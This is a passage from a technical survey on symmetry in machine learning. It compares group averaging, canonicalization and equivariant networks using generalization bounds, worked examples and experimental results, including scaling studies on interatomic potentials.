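| Invariant | 0.096 | 75.5 | 3.9 |

The order matches the theory, although the last row also reflects a change of architecture. Two other experiments use the same type of network to compare averaging with canonicalization. On ModelNet40 shapes aligned to their principal axes, accuracy was 76.0 percent with averaging over the eight sign choices, 74.2 percent with a rule that fixed the signs, and 72.9 percent with arbitrary signs. On rotated digits, accuracy was 97.3 percent with averaging over four quarter turns, 96.5 percent with learned canonicalization, and 94.7 percent with the plain network.

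The result for digits depends on the setup. Kaba and colleagues had reported an error of 2.41 percent for learned canonicalization with four rotations. That is an accuracy of 97.6 percent, slightly above the 97.3 percent that Sverdlov and colleagues obtained with averaging.

The gap between canonicalization and an invariant architecture can be much larger. In one task, the input is the weights of a small network that encodes an image, and reordering the hidden units leaves the encoded image unchanged. On digit images, accuracy was 16 percent for an ordinary network, 31 percent with canonicalization and 87 percent for an architecture designed for this symmetry.

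### When canonicalization has the lower error

*Generalization Bounds for Canonicalization* (Tahmasebi and Jegelka, 2025) reaches a more favorable conclusion. Suppose the available functions f form a vector space that the group maps to itself, such as the polynomials up to some degree. If the group is finite, Sf is also in this space, and canonicalizing Sf leaves it unchanged because it is invariant. Canonicalization can therefore produce every function that averaging can.

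Canonicalizing linear functions can produce invariant functions that averaging them cannot. Averaging a linear function over permutations always gives a multiple of x₁ + … + x_d, which leaves one weight to fit. Canonicalizing by sorting the inputs before applying a linear function can give any weighted sum of the sorted values, including the minimum, maximum and median, so there are d weights to fit.

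More weights allow a better fit but require more data. Let D be the number of independent functions before averaging and D_G the number after it, and let m be the number of examples and σ² the noise variance. Up to constants, the bounds on the total error are

- σ²D/m + a_c for canonicalization,
- σ²D_G/m + a_S for averaging,

where a_c and a_S are the smallest errors that each method could achieve with perfect knowledge of the target. Since a_c ≤ a_S, averaging has the lower bound for small samples. If a_c < a_S, canonicalization has the lower bound once m exceeds σ²(D − D_G)/(a_S − a_c).

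For example, let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal inputs and let the target be |x₁ − x₂|. If canonicalization sorts the inputs, a linear function of the sorted inputs represents the target exactly, and noise adds an expected error of about 2σ²/m. Averaged linear functions have the form t(x₁ + x₂). The best choice is t = 0, which leaves an error of 2, and estimating t adds about σ²/m. With σ² = 100, canonicalization has the lower error above about 50 examples. If the target is x₁ + x₂, both methods can represent it, and averaging has about half the error of canonicalization at every sample size.

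Tahmasebi and Jegelka also trained a network with 20 hidden units on clouds of five points in five dimensions, either averaging over all 120 permutations of the points or sorting the points lexicographically.

| Training examples | Test loss with averaging | Test loss with sorting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.425 | 0.471 |
| 100 | 0.367 | 0.290 |
| 1,000 | 0.365 | 0.280 |

With 10 examples, the difference is smaller than the spread between repeated runs, so only the advantage of sorting with more data is clear.

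This is consistent with the results of Sverdlov and colleagues, who bound the difference between test loss and training loss. A model that always outputs 0 has almost the same loss on both, however inaccurate it is. Tahmasebi and Jegelka bound the total error, including the part that more data cannot remove. In their experiment, the averaged network barely improved between 100 and 1,000 examples, as expected if its small size limited its accuracy. This limit should matter less for larger networks. Siegel and colleagues found the same approximation rates for ordinary and frame-averaged networks, and they attribute practical differences to the amount of data needed and the ease of training.

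### Averages over 60 rotations and an equivariant network

*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) compares an equivariant architecture, canonicalization by principal axes, and averaging over 4, 12 and 60 rotations. The networks learned to predict simulated three-dimensional motion whose rules are exactly symmetric under rotation. Wang trained them on a limited range of orientations and tested them on others.

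Averaging over 4 rotations left the error in unseen orientations 466 times as large as in familiar ones. With 12 rotations the ratio was 96, and with 60 it was 1.16. With 60 rotations, rotating the input and rotating the output still gave results that differed by about 1 percent, and each prediction took 85 times as long as a single run. The equivariant network and canonicalization both had a ratio of 1.00 and deviated from equivariance by less than one part in a million. Each of their predictions took about as long as a single run.

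The 60 rotations that map an icosahedron to itself form a group, so averaging over them gives exact symmetry under these rotations but not under others. For functions on a sphere, this average agrees with the full rotation average for all polynomials up to degree 5. At degree 6, some polynomial is invariant under all 60 rotations but not constant on the sphere, and averaging over them leaves it unchanged. Larger finite groups of rotations consist of turns about a single axis, with or without half turns that reverse it, so they cannot approximate all rotations of space.

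As two eigenvalues approached each other, the deviation of the canonicalized network grew almost in inverse proportion to the gap between them. It was only 5 × 10⁻⁵ at a gap of 7 × 10⁻⁴, so Wang saw no large errors in the range tested. The simulated rules consist of the same kinds of operations as the equivariant network, which favors that network. An error that is equal in all orientations can still be large. In a related three-dimensional test, the equivariant network's squared error was 43 percent of that from predicting no change.

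## When does averaging over a group make predictions worse?

If both the target and the input distribution are invariant, averaging a predictor over the group cannot increase its squared error. If either condition fails, averaging can make predictions worse.

### Targets that are not invariant

Let the input distribution μ be invariant, and split both the target and the predictor into a group average and a non-invariant part, f* = Sf* + f*⊥ and f = Sf + f⊥. The invariant and non-invariant parts of f − f* are orthogonal, so before averaging the error is

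‖f − f*‖² = ‖Sf − Sf*‖² + ‖f⊥ − f*⊥‖².

Averaging replaces f⊥ with 0, which gives

‖Sf − f*‖² = ‖Sf − Sf*‖² + ‖f*⊥‖².

Averaging therefore lowers the error if and only if

‖f*⊥‖² < ‖f⊥ − f*⊥‖².

Averaging helps exactly when f⊥, the non-invariant part of f, predicts the non-invariant part of the target, f*⊥, worse than a constant 0 would. Expanding the square turns this condition into ‖f⊥‖² > 2⟨f⊥, f*⊥⟩. If f⊥ is not zero, the condition holds whenever f⊥ and f*⊥ are orthogonal or negatively correlated, and also whenever ‖f⊥‖ is more than twice ‖f*⊥‖.

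For example, let x be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let the group be the sign flip, and let the target be 1 + 0.5x. A prediction a + bx has mean squared error (a − 1)² + (b − 0.5)² before averaging and (a − 1)² + 0.25 after.

| Prediction | Error before averaging | Error after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 + 0.9x | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 | 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29 |
| 1.2 − 0.2x | 0.04 + 0.49 = 0.53 | 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29 |

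Averaging helps if b is negative or greater than 1. A slope of 0.9 is nearly twice the true slope but still predicts better than a slope of 0.

The digits 6 and 9 are an extreme case. Suppose that rotating any 6 by a half turn produces an equally common 9, and let the target be +1 for a 6 and −1 for a 9. Then Sf* = 0 and ‖f*⊥‖² = 1. A network that outputs 0.8 for every 6 and −0.8 for every 9 has an error of 0.04 and classifies every digit correctly. Averaging its outputs over the identity and the half turn gives 0 for every image, so the error rises to 1 and the output no longer distinguishes the two digits.

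Many symmetries are only approximate, such as mirror symmetry in medical images, an example given by Tahmasebi and Weber. Whether averaging helps then depends on the amount of data. Suppose we fit least squares to n examples with d independent standard normal inputs and noise variance σ², the group changes the sign of x₁, and the target gives x₁ a small weight θ₁. Averaging sets the fitted weight on x₁ to 0, which adds θ₁² to the expected squared error but removes σ²/(n − d − 1), the error from estimating that weight. With d = 10, σ² = 1 and θ₁ = 0.1, averaging lowers the expected error for fewer than 111 examples and raises it for more.

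Wang broke the rotation symmetry of a simulated world. This raised the equivariant network's error in unseen orientations, but even past 50 percent symmetry breaking, the error stayed below that of an ordinary network trained without rotated copies of the data.

### Inputs in a standard orientation

Averaging can also make predictions worse when the target is invariant but the input distribution is not. Suppose all the data are at x = +1, the target is 0 everywhere, and the predictor has f(+1) = 0 and f(−1) = 2. Averaging f over the sign flip gives 1 at both points, so the error on the data rises from 0 to 1.

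The earlier proof that f⊥ is orthogonal to every invariant function replaces x with g⁻¹x in an integral over μ, which requires μ to be invariant. Here μ is not invariant, because the substitution would move all the probability from +1 to −1. At x = +1, Sf − f* is 1 and f⊥ is −1, so their inner product is −1 instead of 0. The error before averaging is therefore 1 + 2·(−1) + 1 = 0.

If the target is invariant, the averaged predictor is still at least as accurate on the original data as f is on randomly transformed data, because squared error is convex. In the example, f has a mean squared error of (0 + 4)/2 = 2 on randomly flipped inputs, while the averaged predictor has an error of 1.

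A network trained only on inputs in a standard orientation can be very inaccurate on inputs far from that orientation, and averaging includes its outputs for all orientations. In experiments by Lawrence and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 78.1 percent of the upright household shapes in ModelNet40, but only 16.9 percent after random rotations. Canonicalization avoids this problem if it returns each input to the orientation used in training.

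Averaging can make predictions worse when inputs are correlated, even if the network is accurate on its own data. Suppose the target is θx₁, the group changes the sign of x₂, and x₁ and x₂ are normal with variance 1 and correlation ρ. Averaging a least-squares fit w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ over the group removes the second term. If ρ is close to 1, the data determine w₁ + w₂ accurately but not the two weights separately. The errors in w₁ and w₂ then usually nearly cancel in the original fit, but averaging removes the w₂ term and leaves the error in w₁.

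A theorem by Lawrence and colleagues gives the expected excess errors:

- 2σ²/(n − 3) for ordinary least squares,
- σ²/((1 − ρ²)(n − 3)) after averaging,
- σ²/(n − 2) for fitting w₁ alone, which is equivalent to training on all transformed copies.

With n = 23, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.9, these are 0.10, 0.26 and 0.048. Averaging afterwards hurts whenever ρ² > 1/2, but training on transformed copies helps for every ρ. The theorem requires more examples than weights. Lawrence and colleagues prove that with fewer, training on transformed copies can hurt too, for instance if invariant and non-invariant features are strongly correlated along a few directions. The non-invariant features then carry useful information about the target, and training on transformed copies prevents the model from using it.

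### When orientation predicts the label

Lawrence and colleagues compared four ways of training on datasets with strongly preferred orientations, testing each on the unrotated test set. QM7b and QM9 are collections of small molecules whose dipole moments the network had to predict. Errors are in thousandths of an atomic unit for QM7b and thousandths of a debye for QM9.

| Method | ModelNet40, accuracy in percent | Handwritten digits, accuracy in percent | QM7b, error | QM9, error |
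|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 78.1 | 98.8 | 100 | 275 |
| Trained on rotated copies | 62.0 | 97.6 | 52 | 245 |
| Averaged over rotations | 61.9 | 98.0 | 43 | 217 |
| Equivariant network | 60.1 | 98.0 | 41 | 131 |

Symmetry lowered accuracy on the shapes and slightly on the digits, but clearly helped on the molecules. One reason may be that a shape's orientation helps predict its class. When Lawrence and colleagues tried to predict labels from orientation alone, they got 12.5 percent accuracy on ModelNet40, compared with 8.9 percent after random rotations. For the three QM9 properties they list, orientation reduced the error by only 2 to 5 percent. When they rotated every QM7b molecule so that its dipole pointed along the z-axis, the ordinary network did better than the equivariant one.

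This does not explain why symmetry helps so much on aligned molecules. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that the parts of a molecule are less aligned than the whole. A classifier distinguished original from rotated QM9 molecules with 98.3 percent accuracy, but its accuracy was only 65.9 percent on small neighborhoods of atoms. A network that treats the same chemical group alike in every orientation can therefore learn from more examples of it. They consider this explanation plausible but have not shown that it causes the gain.

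Permutations can have the same problem. Lawrence and colleagues discuss a language model trained to generate crystals as text, which performed worse when the atoms in its training data were listed in random order. The order has no physical meaning, but the dataset followed a convention for it, and a classifier could detect shuffled lists with 95 percent accuracy.

### Trading variance for bias

Chen and colleagues bound the harm that averaging can do when the data are only approximately invariant. Their bound uses the Wasserstein distance W₁, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another.

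Let f(X) be an estimator of an unknown quantity, and let w be the mean of W₁(f(gX), f(X)) over the group. Averaging then shifts the estimator's expected value by at most w. If V is the mean variance of f along orbits, the change in mean squared error lies between −V − Δ and −V + Δ, where

Δ = w(w + 2|bias of f| + 4 max|f|).

Averaging therefore always helps if V > Δ. If the data are exactly invariant, w = 0 and the error falls by exactly V.

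For example, suppose X is +1 with probability 0.55 and −1 otherwise, and we use f(X) = X to estimate 0. Flipping the sign moves probability 0.1 a distance of 2, so W₁ is 0.2 for the flip and 0 for the identity, which gives w = 0.1. The bias is 0.1, so Δ = 0.1(0.1 + 0.2 + 4) = 0.43. Since V = 1, averaging must reduce the error by at least 0.57, and the actual reduction is 1.

The bound is often too loose to determine whether averaging helps or hurts. In the example with all data at +1, w = 1, V = 1 and Δ = 9, so the bound only places the change between −10 and 8, while the true change is +1.

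Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of the data. Their bound on the test loss has an extra term proportional to the mean of W₁(X, gX), where X includes the label. This term is large if a transformation changes the correct label, but also if it only produces inputs that rarely occur. Augmentation also reduces variance, so it can still give the better bound overall.

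### Partial invariance

Instead of removing the non-invariant part of a predictor entirely, one can shrink it, using Sf + t·f⊥ with t between 0 and 1. For invariant inputs, the error is smallest at

t = ⟨f⊥, f*⊥⟩/‖f⊥‖²,

or at the nearer end of the interval if this value lies outside it. For the prediction 1.2 + 0.9x above, t = 5/9 reduces the error to 0.04, compared with 0.20 without averaging and 0.29 with full averaging. For 1.2 − 0.2x the formula is negative, so full averaging is best. In practice f*⊥ is unknown, and one would choose t on held-out data. Shrinking by t reduces the mean squared difference between f(x) and f(gx) by the factor t², so it enforces approximate symmetry in the sense of Tahmasebi and Weber with ε = t².

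Another option is to average over only some of the transformations. Averaging a digit classifier over rotations of up to 20 degrees makes it less sensitive to slanted handwriting without making it treat 6 and 9 as the same digit. These rotations do not form a group, so the result is only approximately invariant. Lawrence and colleagues mention a 2020 method by Benton and colleagues that learns a suitable range of transformations from the data.

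The training loss can also encourage symmetry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, tested this on interatomic potentials, networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. They added a penalty for errors on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule, which made training take six times as much compute. The error fell slightly faster with more data, but no faster with more compute. They estimate that, for the same total compute, the sixfold overhead raises the loss by a factor of about 6^0.14 ≈ 1.29.

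Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, used a training objective that encourages an ordinary transformer's internal representations to transform consistently under rotations. The transformer performed about as well as leading equivariant networks on a large, diverse collection of molecules.

### Does exact symmetry still help large models?

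With enough data, a network might learn a symmetry without having it built in, but building it in can still help. *Zatom-1* (2026) introduces a model for molecules and materials, and a rotation-equivariant version of it learned faster and achieved higher validation scores on molecular tasks. Many researchers had expected equivariant models to be slower, harder to train and generally inferior because AlphaFold 3 succeeded without built-in equivariance.

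Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared a standard transformer with one that is equivariant under rotations, translations and reflections. The networks had to predict how colliding rigid objects move, using 400,000 simulated trajectories. Training budgets ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. For a budget of C operations, the best losses followed the curves

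1.03/C^0.268 for the standard transformer and 0.14/C^0.236 for the equivariant one.

The equivariant transformer's loss was about half the standard transformer's throughout this range. The fitted curves imply that its advantage shrinks from 56 to 45 percent, but the exponents are too uncertain to establish a trend. When data were scarce, training the standard transformer on transformed copies for thousands of passes made it as data-efficient as the equivariant one. Brehmer and colleagues counted idealized operations, and actual training times for the same count could differ by a factor of ten.

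Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found a larger effect. They trained four types of network on up to 34 million molecules and fitted a loss proportional to C^(−γ).

| Network | Geometric features | γ | Loss after ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw relative positions | 0.142 | 72 percent |
| EGNN | Equivariant vectors | 0.173 | 67 percent |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.255 | 56 percent |
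| eSEN | Higher-order equivariant features | 0.403 | 40 percent |

The equivariant networks' advantage therefore grew with compute. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained on 1 percent of the data for 100 passes, rotated copies kept the unconstrained network from overfitting, but that network still fell further behind eSEN as compute increased.

Symmetry alone cannot explain these differences, because γ more than doubles among the three networks with built-in symmetry. γ also rose within eSEN when the maximum order of the features increased from 2 to 4, although the network is equivariant in both cases. The richer features must account for much of the gain. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also point out that rotations remove only three of the roughly 3n dimensions of a molecule with n atoms, too few to explain such a change in the exponent. Their largest models had to fit on a single 40 GB graphics processor.

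In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about rotations. They report that, with large training sets, potentials without built-in rotation symmetry can be both faster and more accurate than constrained ones. Their network, the Point-Edge Transformer (PET), is still exactly symmetric under permutations and translations.

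They justify this choice by estimating how many transformed copies a network would need in training. If the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 ångström, then an atom 4 ångström from the center has about 4π·4²/0.1² ≈ 20,000 distinguishable positions on its sphere. Including rotations about the axis through that atom gives about 5 million orientations. Both numbers are far smaller than the 30! ≈ 2.7 × 10³² orderings of 30 neighboring atoms. Large datasets also contain similar arrangements of atoms in many orientations, so they already include some of the rotated copies.

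*Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) extended PET to dipoles, magnetic shielding and electron densities. As the network grew from 2.8 to 64.9 million parameters, both its prediction error and its deviation from equivariance generally fell. The paper also points out that equivariant networks need high-order features to represent quantities that vary rapidly with direction, but the computation they require rises so steeply with order that designers often leave them out. On the electronic structure of gold crystals, MACE, a widely used equivariant network, often did no better than predicting zero for the components above its highest feature order. PET learned all the components. MACE also did so when it had enough orders, but PET was 1.7 times as fast as a MACE model of the same size.

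Learned symmetry is less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that large image classifiers can learn to be about as equivariant as specialized designs. However, they are less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less so on images unlike the training data. When Wang trained ordinary networks on a limited range of orientations, their error was typically 13 to 25 times as large in unseen orientations as in familiar ones. Training on rotations from the whole group reduced this ratio to between 1.06 and 1.46. The equivariant networks had no such gap, but they were no more accurate in the familiar orientations.

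Built-in symmetry does not guarantee a reliable simulation either. Ananth and Yue (2026) prove in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials* that a potential with tiny average errors in energy and force can still make a simulation settle into the wrong distribution of atomic positions. Under additional assumptions, this can happen even if the potential has all the correct spatial symmetries. The proofs use worst-case constructions, so they do not show that any potential in use fails this way.

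If an unconstrained network is inaccurate, averaging it over rotations may not help much. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that averaging at test time lowered the loss by a constant factor without changing γ, and that the benefit leveled off after a few rotations. Abbott and colleagues used PET to predict the infrared and Raman spectra of 7,184 molecules. The least accurate spectra depended strongly on the molecule's orientation, which suggested that broken symmetry caused the errors. But averaging over 24 orientations clearly improved only one of them, the spectrum of 4-bromobenzaldehyde, whose similarity to the reference rose from 0.89 to 0.96. Abbott and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to kinds of molecules that were rare in the training data.
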